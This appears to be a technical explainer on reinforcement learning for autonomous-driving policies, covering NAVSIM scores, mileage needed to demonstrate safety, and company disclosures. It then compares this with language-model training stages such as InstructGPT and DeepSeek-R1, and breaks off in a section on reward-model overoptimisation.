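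Its teacher, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and learned from random weights in about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. Recorded nuPlan scenes supplied the starting positions, destinations and traffic, but not actions to copy. The reward is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The terms h, g and q are the penalty, goal bonus and quality scores described earlier, and H is the number of steps in a rollout, 110. Colliding or leaving the road sets d to 1, which cancels the other terms for that step; otherwise d is 0.

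To train the camera-based student policy, the software runs the teacher for 20 steps from a recorded scene. The student receives the camera images from the same moment and proposes 64 paths. Training moves only the closest proposal towards the teacher's path, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to predict the six components of the NAVSIM score, and the car follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

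The teacher's main advantage over recorded driving is that it can also show how to turn left in a scene where the human drove straight on. With a small version of the vision network, training on human paths gave a NAVSIM score of 93.92 and training on the teacher's paths gave 93.61. Adding its paths for alternative destinations raised the score to 94.41. The teacher's paths were no better than human ones as examples, but the teacher could supply more of them.

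### What beating the human score means

The full system, which also trained on 237,000 simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM's navtest scenes. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8.

| Component | Human driver | DriveZero with simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
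| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall score | 94.8 | 95.3 |

For each plan, NAVSIM multiplies the collision and drivable-area scores by a weighted average in which time to collision and progress each count 5/12 and comfort counts 2/12. The human average is

$$\frac{5\times100+2\times99.9+5\times87.5}{12}=94.8$$

Humans therefore lose points almost entirely by making less progress. DriveZero gains about 2.1 points from greater progress, but loses about 1.1 through shorter times to collision and roughly another half a point through collisions and leaving the road.

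The system did not drive more safely than people. Its collision score of 99.2 means that at least eight plans in 1,000 lost points for an at-fault collision, while none of the human paths did. The extra progress is not always an improvement either. PDM-Closed gets 99.9 for progress but only 89.1 overall. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitates although the road looks clear, but the driver may have noticed a pedestrian's glance or a car edging out that the recorded data miss.

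DriveZero also learned to choose paths by predicting this score, whereas the human drivers were only trying to reach their destinations. Navtest, like the rest of NAVSIM, scores single plans rather than continuous driving. The results show only that DriveZero's plans do slightly better than the human drivers on one scoring formula, mainly because they go further.

The closed-loop HUGSIM test is better evidence for the method. DriveZero scored 46.6 without training on HUGSIM, compared with 38.1 for DrivoR-Scale, an imitation policy that used the same collection of simulated scenes. The two also use different vision networks, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

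### Which method to choose

| Method | Human driving | Rendered rollouts | Reward | Closeness to human driving | Evidence nearest to real roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE:SAI's recipe | About 1,800 hours | None | None | Copies human paths | Rebuilt streets |
| RoaD | Yes, also as a guide | Some | None | Stays near the recording | Rebuilt streets |
| OPTED | For the first stage | Some | For the teacher | Moves further away than RoaD | Rebuilt streets |
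| GIGAFLOW, TerraZero | None to copy | None | Yes | May miss conventions | Recorded scenes |
| DriveZero | None to copy | None | For the teacher | Makes more progress than people | Rebuilt streets; road demonstration of the teacher |
| Two-stage recipe | For the first stage | Many, for camera-based policies | Yes | Depends on reward and restraint | Rebuilt streets |

The road demonstration used a version of DriveRL trained with self-play on Xiaomi's own recordings. A small fleet drove with it through dense city traffic, but *DriveZero* gives no distance, takeover rate or comparison with another policy, so the road evidence doesn't favour any of the methods.

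The AlpaSim table for TransFuser and VaVAM is the best like-for-like comparison, because the network and test scenes stay the same while the further training changes. DriveZero's comparison of human and teacher paths is similarly controlled. OPTED's thousandfold saving in simulation is also a like-for-like result, but only for policies that receive object positions. KE:SAI's lead over Alpamayo comes from a comparison of whole systems, and the nuPlan table mixes different training budgets and rewards.

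Reinforcement learning directly on camera images can teach a policy to be cautious when its view is blocked, which is hard to learn from a privileged teacher. Suppose ten images of a parked van look the same, but in one scene a cyclist is hidden behind it. The teacher knows where the cyclist is, so it brakes in that scene and drives on at full speed in the other nine. OPTED trains its camera-based students to minimise absolute distance, and the best single answer under that loss is the median of the ten examples, which is to drive on. A student that learns from its own collisions would be penalised for hitting the cyclist, and with a large enough penalty it would slow down for every van that blocks its view.

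Engineers can reduce this problem by hiding from the teacher whatever the student can't see. If they can't do that reliably but have enough compute for the rendering, the two-stage recipe is better when the right action depends on what the cameras might be missing.

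## Judging whether the trained policy is safe enough

A high return at the end of training shows only that a policy does well on its own reward in its own simulator. A sensible order for further tests is from cheapest to most expensive: driving in closed loop on held-out scenes, scoring on measures the reward left out, driving in traffic the policy has not encountered, driving on public roads with a safety driver, and finally driving there without one. If a team retrains a policy on the scenes it failed, those scenes no longer count as held out.

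### Scenes split by difficulty

If reinforcement learning makes a policy much better in hard scenes and slightly worse in ordinary ones, the average failure rate may rise or fall depending on the proportion of hard scenes in the test.

| Failure rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Hard scenes | 10% | 6% |
| Average if half the scenes are hard | 5.05% | 3.06% |
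| Average if 1 in 100 is hard | 0.199% | 0.179% |
| Average if 1 in 1,000 is hard | 0.110% | 0.126% |

The same policy can look 39 per cent better, 10 per cent better or 15 per cent worse, depending on the mix of scenes in the test. It improves on rare, hard scenes but gets worse on ordinary roads, so a test dominated by one kind of scene makes the result on the other hard to see. In Waymo's 2022 experiment, BC-SAC similarly led on the hardest scenes but not on the full test set. Engineers should therefore report results for each kind of scene separately, then weight them by how often that kind occurs where the car will drive.

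Published averages also hide such differences. On the closed-loop test HUGSIM, *DriveZero* reports an average of 39.4 for its camera-based policy before it added simulated scenes, and 38.5 for GigaPixel, a rival that also learned from a reinforcement learning teacher. DriveZero scored higher on easy scenes (78.5 to 67.4) and extreme ones (28.7 to 21.6), but lower on medium scenes (47.2 to 51.9) and hard ones (16.0 to 19.1). Adding the simulated scenes put DriveZero ahead in all four groups.

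### Measures outside the reward

Zhu and colleagues found that when a policy is trained on a benchmark's score, qualities that the score leaves out can get worse, so such a policy needs a second measure. Even within the score, some parts can improve while others get worse. The table compares the NAVSIM results in *DriveZero* with the earlier ones that Lian and colleagues list for two models without reinforcement learning.

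| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 → 89.1 | 86.8 → 90.8 |
| No at-fault collision | 96.9 → 98.4 | 98.3 → 97.9 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 92.4 → 95.6 | 95.1 → 97.3 |
| Time to collision | 88.1 → 98.0 | 94.3 → 94.9 |
| Progress | 75.8 → 81.9 | 81.1 → 87.3 |

AutoVLA improved on every measure. ReCogDrive's overall score rose by four points while its collision measure got slightly worse, although the two papers may not have tested exactly the same version of the model. A reader who looks only at the overall score would not know to check the collision measure.

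A measure from outside the benchmark can reveal problems that the benchmark misses. DriveRL, the privileged teacher in *DriveZero*, trained on a reward that includes comfort, and it scores 99.0 for comfort on the first version of NAVSIM, which would suggest a smooth ride. On the second version's extended comfort measure, it scores 18.2 on recorded views and 10.9 on synthetic ones, while LTF, an imitation policy, scores 79.1 and 76.0.

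The team should choose the extra measures before seeing any results and keep them out of the reward. If it later adds one to the reward, it needs another measure for testing.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Policies trained without self-play can also overfit to their training traffic. *Waymax* (2023), which describes a simulator from Waymo, reports that a policy trained among rule-based IDM cars collided more than four times as often in log replay as among IDM cars. Log replay itself probably causes some of that increase, since replayed cars cannot brake in response to the policy's car.

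Testing in the training traffic can also hide an improvement. Xiaomi's team found that self-play brought DriveRL little benefit on nuPlan, and attributed this to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which does not reward more natural interaction. This explanation is plausible, but *DriveZero* does not repeat the comparison in more realistic traffic.

These tests still depend on the simulator, however varied the traffic. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objects to companies using simulated data both to build and to validate their simulators, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. The self-driving company Waabi answers such doubts with a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent, calculated by its own method of pairing simulated tests with real ones. This is the right kind of test, but the score is again an average.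 Quiet driving is easy to reproduce, so separate scores for emergency braking or near misses would be better evidence of safety.

### With and without a safety driver

On public roads, a safety driver prevents many of the crashes that the policy would have caused, so engineers have to study takeovers. The raw count is misleading, as DriveIRL's mandatory takeovers showed. *DRARL* (2025) sorts robotaxi takeovers by cause, sets aside those not caused by a fault in the policy, and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to correct the faults behind the rest. Developers can also simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in.

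Driving without anyone on board demands far greater reliability than driver assistance does. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the gradual development of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Crash rates help explain why. A car that needs a human to take over once every 10,000 miles would seem dependable to its owner, but American drivers have a reported crash only about once every 526,000 miles, though not every takeover prevents a crash. Waabi took an intermediate step by running its system without a human on a closed course before attempting the same on public roads, according to its post *From closed course to public roads* (2025).

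### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety. If the death rate per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The distance at which a car with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing no deaths is

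$$n=\frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

If a fleet covers this distance without a death, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. The same conclusion requires about 435 million miles if one person dies, and about 578 million if two do. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gives the required distance as 291 million miles without a fatal crash.

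A car that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. A death within that distance is therefore poor evidence that a car is dangerous.

Kalra and Paddock repeat the calculation for more common events and for more demanding claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
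|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20 per cent chance of missing the improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the table, because the formula for 275 million miles does not use that distribution, and a fleet driving 11 billion miles would have about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work. The objection matters more for real fleets with only a few fatal crashes.

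Kalra and Paddock estimated in 2016 that a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Even if there were no deaths over that distance, it would only rule out rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. But it is enough to learn a good deal about injury rates, especially if they differ greatly from those of human drivers.

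### Comparing two versions of the software

Waymo's miles come from years of changing software, so they don't show whether the latest version is safer than the one before. To compare two versions, a company has to measure both rates. If they are λ₁ for the old version and λ₂ for the new one, each version has to drive about

$$n=(1.645+0.842)^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

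miles to show a reduction with the same confidence and the same chance of missing it as in the table's last row. For a true reduction of 20 per cent, this gives:

| Event | Rate with the old version | Miles for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 25.5 billion |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 146 million |
| Takeover | 1 per 1,000 miles | 280,000 |

If the old version crashes a tenth as often as people do, showing a further 20 per cent reduction in crashes takes about 1.5 billion miles of driving with each version. The company can therefore use road driving to compare versions only on frequent events, such as takeovers, hard braking or close passes. These events are useful if their rates rise and fall with the crash rate, which the company can check on older versions that have driven long distances.

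The two versions also need to drive on comparable roads. Owners of driver-assistance cars decide when to switch the system on, and may avoid using it in difficult traffic. Assigning the versions at random to cars on the same routes removes this problem.

Simulation has an advantage here, because the old and new versions of the policy can drive the same scenes. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 80. If they drove different scenes, the difference of 20 would be only 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Suppose instead that they drove the same scenes and 70 of the failures were shared, leaving 30 scenes that only the old version failed and 10 that only the new one failed. The shared failures cancel out, and the difference of 20 is now 3.2 times its standard error. Engineers can also watch the 10 new failures, which may show a fault that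 isn't apparent from the lower total.

### What companies disclose

Waymo describes its process in the most detail. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it divides the work between a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. The Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. The company then tests the trained Driver in simulation and releases it only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

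Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, and that the Critic checks comfort and compliance with traffic law as well as safety. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". However, the Critic is not fully independent of the Driver, because Waymo adapts both of them and the Simulator from the same foundation model. If that model does not recognise an unusual hazard, all three may miss it. The Critic's feedback is also a training signal, so an independent measure is as necessary here as with a benchmark score. Neither post specifies the reward or compares results before and after reinforcement learning.

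Tesla discloses much less. Its notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system, are reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). They credit an upgraded reinforcement learning stage with "improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios" but give no figure. Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) shows the same sentence in the notes for version 14.3.7, released in August, again without a figure. Both sets of notes also list a new vision encoder and faster reactions, so if the driving improved, it would be unclear which change was responsible. In *Article 39*, Tesla writes that its network learns patterns that imitate good human driving. These statements suggest that Tesla uses imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but they don't describe how it carries out either stage.

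The British company Wayve began with reinforcement learning. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes its first demonstration, in which a car learned to drive in a day while a safety driver occasionally corrected it. The University of Cambridge's *Wayve autonomous car* reports that the company now trains on tens of petabytes of data from its safety drivers and tests on roads and in simulation. Neither explains what part reinforcement learning plays in the current system.

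### The dispute over a separate safety layer

Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He points out that even the largest AI models still produce false information, and that a moving car cannot retry a decision.

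Wayve argues against hand-written safety rules because nobody can write them for unforeseen situations. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such cases. He argues that human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

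Despite these arguments, the two designs overlap. Wayve's network also produces a map of the unfolding situation and identifies safe paths. Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, although Reuters describes the approach as rules-based. The main disagreement is over whether the check should be separate from the driving network and have fixed limits that the network cannot override.

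A separate layer helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path once every million miles and the layer misses one in 100 such paths. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once every 100 million miles. But if half the dangerous paths arise because the perception software failed to detect someone, and the layer uses the same perception, the layer misses all of that half, and a dangerous path gets through about once every two million miles. In Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the foundation model that generates paths also produces signals for checking them, so some shared failures seem possible.

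Waymo and Wayve both have a commercial interest in their position. Strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has a long record and maps, while Wayve wants to enter new cities without mapping them or writing local rules. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he would not call either technology safer. The most informative test would run the same policy on the same scenes with and without the layer, including scenes that the layer's rules did not anticipate. Neither company's statements include this comparison.

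For now, Waymo's argument for keeping a separate layer in driverless cars is stronger than Wayve's objection, because the layer can block some dangerous paths even if the policy has learned the wrong behavior from its reward. Wayve's objection is still a good reason to test how the layer behaves in unfamiliar situations, where stopping abruptly may be dangerous.

### What road driving shows about reinforcement learning

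Two research systems provide further evidence from road driving. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes how the Chinese company Baidu learned a reward from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and used it in a motion planner. DriveRL's road demonstration relied on separate software to detect objects and map the road, so it did not test Xiaomi's camera-based policy.

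| Company | Disclosed practice | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Reinforcement learning in simulation, with a Critic and a validation layer | A tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles |
| Tesla | Imitation of good driving and a reinforcement learning stage | "Improvements", without a figure |
| Wayve | Training on safety drivers' data | Tests in hundreds of cities, without a crash rate |
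| Baidu | A reward learned from expert driving | "Good performance" over 25,000 miles |
| Xiaomi | Self-play with real recordings as starting points | A demonstration in dense traffic |

Waymo's figure, which comes from its own peer-reviewed research, is the only strong safety result in the table. It measures the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer, so it cannot be credited to reinforcement learning.

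Tesla also claims that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers, but the comparison is faulty. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla compares its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal rate that includes much milder crashes. Tesla also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Jacobs, in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, adds that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was active within the previous five seconds, while the federal standard uses 30 seconds.

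None of these sources compares the same car on the road before and after reinforcement learning. A company could run such a test by randomly assigning the imitation policy and the fine-tuned policy to cars with safety drivers, keeping the sensors, maps and validation layer the same, and counting takeovers and blocked paths. At one takeover per 1,000 miles, 280,000 miles with each policy would be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a company of that size could cover that distance.

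Tracing a particular robotaxi crash to a reward would be harder. Investigators would need the reward, the policy before and after training, and a simulation that reproduces the crash. They would then have to show that correcting the reward and retraining the policy, without changing the perception software, removes the dangerous behaviour. Outsiders cannot do this from the Waymo and Tesla statements above, which do not include the rewards for the deployed systems.

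## The same recipe in language models and agents

Self-driving companies disclose little about what reinforcement learning added to their cars' driving. Developers of language models have published far more, and the two fields share many methods. For example, driving researchers adopted GRPO, an algorithm first used for language models.

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is one complete answer.

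### How the stages correspond

| Language model | Driving policy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: predict the next token of web pages and books | Behaviour cloning on all recorded driving | Same loss, but most of the text does not demonstrate the task |
| Supervised fine-tuning: predict the tokens of good example answers | Behaviour cloning on selected expert driving | Nearly exact |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a learned model of people's preferences scores each answer | Reward learned from comparisons of trajectories | Same formula, but rare in driving |
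| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards: software compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests | Simulator scores for collisions and progress | Loose, because these scores cover only part of good driving |
| Reinforcement learning for agents: the model uses tools over many steps and earns a reward for completing the task | Closed-loop rollouts | Similar structure, different environment |

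The supervised stages of training for driving policies and language models match because both maximise the log-probability of what a person did. A language model can also accumulate errors, as a driving policy can, because it has to continue from its own earlier tokens.

The environments are much less alike than the recipes. When a language model picks a token, the software adds it to the text, so the next state is known exactly. A model that practises maths problems is doing the same thing it will do in use. But a driving simulator has to estimate how other people will react and what the cameras will record.

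### InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, using the same formula as for comparisons of trajectories.
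3. PPO trained the model to raise the reward model's score on 31,000 prompts.

Each rollout ended after one answer, so the training never included a user's reply to the model. NAVSIM similarly scores a single plan.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. That figure reflects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Ouyang and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning also improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. The reward was noisy. Contractors agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, and reward models were 70 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on.

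Three years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the preference reward with a check for correct answers on reasoning tasks. It first trained a model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Software compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases, and a second reward encouraged the right format. The model produced 16 answers per question and about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

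R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning to produce R1.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Code editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
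| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

The second imitation stage improved code editing about as much as the reinforcement learning before it, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain R1's success. The readable solutions in the imitation data began as R1-Zero's own correct answers, which people and another model then rewrote. RoaD similarly trains a driving policy on selected rollouts from the policy itself.

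R1-Zero relied more on imitation than GIGAFLOW, which started from random weights and learned to drive without human examples. R1-Zero skipped the second of two imitation stages, but it started from a model that had already learned to imitate 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of maths and code.

### How hard the penalty holds the policy back

InstructGPT's full objective looks much like the one Waymo used for BC-SAC:

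$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

In the first term, x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_SFT is the supervised model, which stays fixed as the reference for the KL penalty. The last term continues imitation, as BC-SAC does, but on pretraining text instead of demonstrations. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tests of translation and reading comprehension. Adding it greatly reduced these declines, and contractors liked the answers no less.

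DeepSeek constrained its policy much more loosely. The KL penalty had a weight β of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, about 26 times for R1-Zero. Drift can still build up, as it can with the moving teacher in CRAFT. DeepSeek also set PPO's clipping parameter ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so the objective rewarded raising a token's probability to as much as 11 times its old value, compared with 1.2 times at ε = 0.2.

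These settings suit tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If we treat a whole answer as one decision, the optimal policy under a fixed reference multiplies the answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. With β = 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over the wrong one. The same β could be harmful in driving. If two paths differ by 0.01 on a benchmark score, the higher-scoring one gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That difference may reflect only a quirk of the scoring formula, yet it would override almost any human driving habit.

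### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The tasks were a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and navigating real streets from written directions. The tests changed something the model had relied on in training, such as the value of the picture cards. Scores are percentages, and the two rows with new commands give the share of correct steps.

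| Test | Before | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation in text, "left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, same change | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation with images, trained in New York and tested in other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

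The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 is so large that the model had probably learned to answer in compass directions regardless of the instructions. Reinforcement learning has a large advantage in the test in new cities, which is more relevant to driving. But it worked only after a suitable amount of supervised fine-tuning. Without any, the model's answers to the card game were too disorganised to earn rewards, and after too much, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under new rules.

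Several papers from 2026 dispute the claim that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning generates far more answers during training than a typical supervised dataset contains. When they gave supervised fine-tuning the same total number of generated answers, it generalised as well, and with a careful mix of data sources it did better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many earlier comparisons used small or early models and data of uneven quality. For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the supervised data.

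These replies weaken the claim that the algorithm itself makes the difference, but the second stage can still be useful. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some methods appeared to beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software. After researchers fixed the bugs, the simple sequence did best.

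### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

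$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Original model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, on maths, code and visual problems, a model looks far better after reinforcement learning when it has one attempt at each problem, but far worse when it has 256. On one maths benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems before reinforcement learning than after it when both versions had 128 attempts. The team checked solutions to some of the hard problems by hand and found at least one validly reasoned answer for nearly all of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the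 result. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than it had before that training, at every number of attempts.

The objective does not require this loss. Under the formula for the KL penalty, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts should end up solving it almost every time. In practice, training falls well short of that optimum. For all six algorithms compared, the trained model's success rate in one attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the original model's success rate in 256 attempts. If a correct answer rarely appears, training rarely reinforces it, while updates for easier problems keep changing the same network. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 fall much further.

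Later work also finds this loss but questions how inevitable it is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems it previously could not, but that as training continues, the model loses the ability to solve others, which increasingly offsets the gain. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's, while restricting them to easier problems could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a teacher's guidance on problems near the limit of the model's ability improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256. Some of the new abilities may come from the teacher, so this result is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation.

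By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

The two positions are closer than they seem when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. The same applies to a drive. Suppose a route contains ten dangerous situations and the imitation policy handles each of them half the time. It completes the route in about 0.1 per cent of attempts (0.5¹⁰). If fine-tuning raises the success rate in each situation to 87 per cent, the policy completes the route 25 per cent of the time. In 256 attempts, the original policy would have only a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the route would usually count as beyond its ability. Fine-tuning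 only made existing skills more reliable, but the car can now complete a route it almost never completed before.

### Forgetting

The second stage can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can in simulation. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them considerably.

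Their explanation is that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the policy already has. Suppose an imitation policy behind a double-parked van waits 50 per cent of the time, creeps forward 10 per cent and pulls out too early 40 per cent. Waiting and creeping are both safe and earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning removes the early departures and ideally keeps the other two in proportion, at 83 and 17 per cent. If the policy instead imitates a teacher that always creeps forward, creeping rises to 100 per cent. Both resulting policies are safe, but the KL divergence from the original policy, which a KL penalty limits, is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 after imitating the teacher.

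Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the original model. In their experiments, divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71 per cent for the language models. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, and supervised training on examples chosen to minimise the divergence did better than reinforcement learning. The language models had only 3 billion parameters, so the relationship may differ in much larger ones.

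### Whether driving results show the same pattern

Some driving results look like sharpening. CRAFT, for instance, only re-ranks paths the policy could already propose. CLEAR's rise from zero to nine completed routes fits the ten-situation example, but its scores don't show what the imitation policy could have done in hundreds of attempts.

GIGAFLOW started with no driving skills, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning can only sharpen skills a model already has. The limits that Yue and colleagues found therefore apply to language models trained in a particular way, with far less exploration relative to the size of the task.

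Reinforcement learning does not always generalise well in driving either. Policies can overfit to the traffic they trained in. CRAFT's improvement carried over only partly to other routes, while KE:SAI's imitation policy did well on six benchmarks.

Forgetting is the hardest pattern to compare. ReCogDrive kept its lane less well after reinforcement learning, but lane-keeping is part of the task it was learning, and its reward left that out. Shenfeld and colleagues measured unrelated skills, and their reward covered the whole of the new task. The closest comparison in driving, by Da Col and colleagues, had the opposite result. Direct reinforcement learning moved the policy further from human driving than imitating a teacher did. The student learned from the teacher in states that it reached itself, which may have kept the two policies closer together.

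### When the score stops measuring success

A learned reward is reliable only near the answers it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score roughly follows

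$$d\,(a-b\log d)$$

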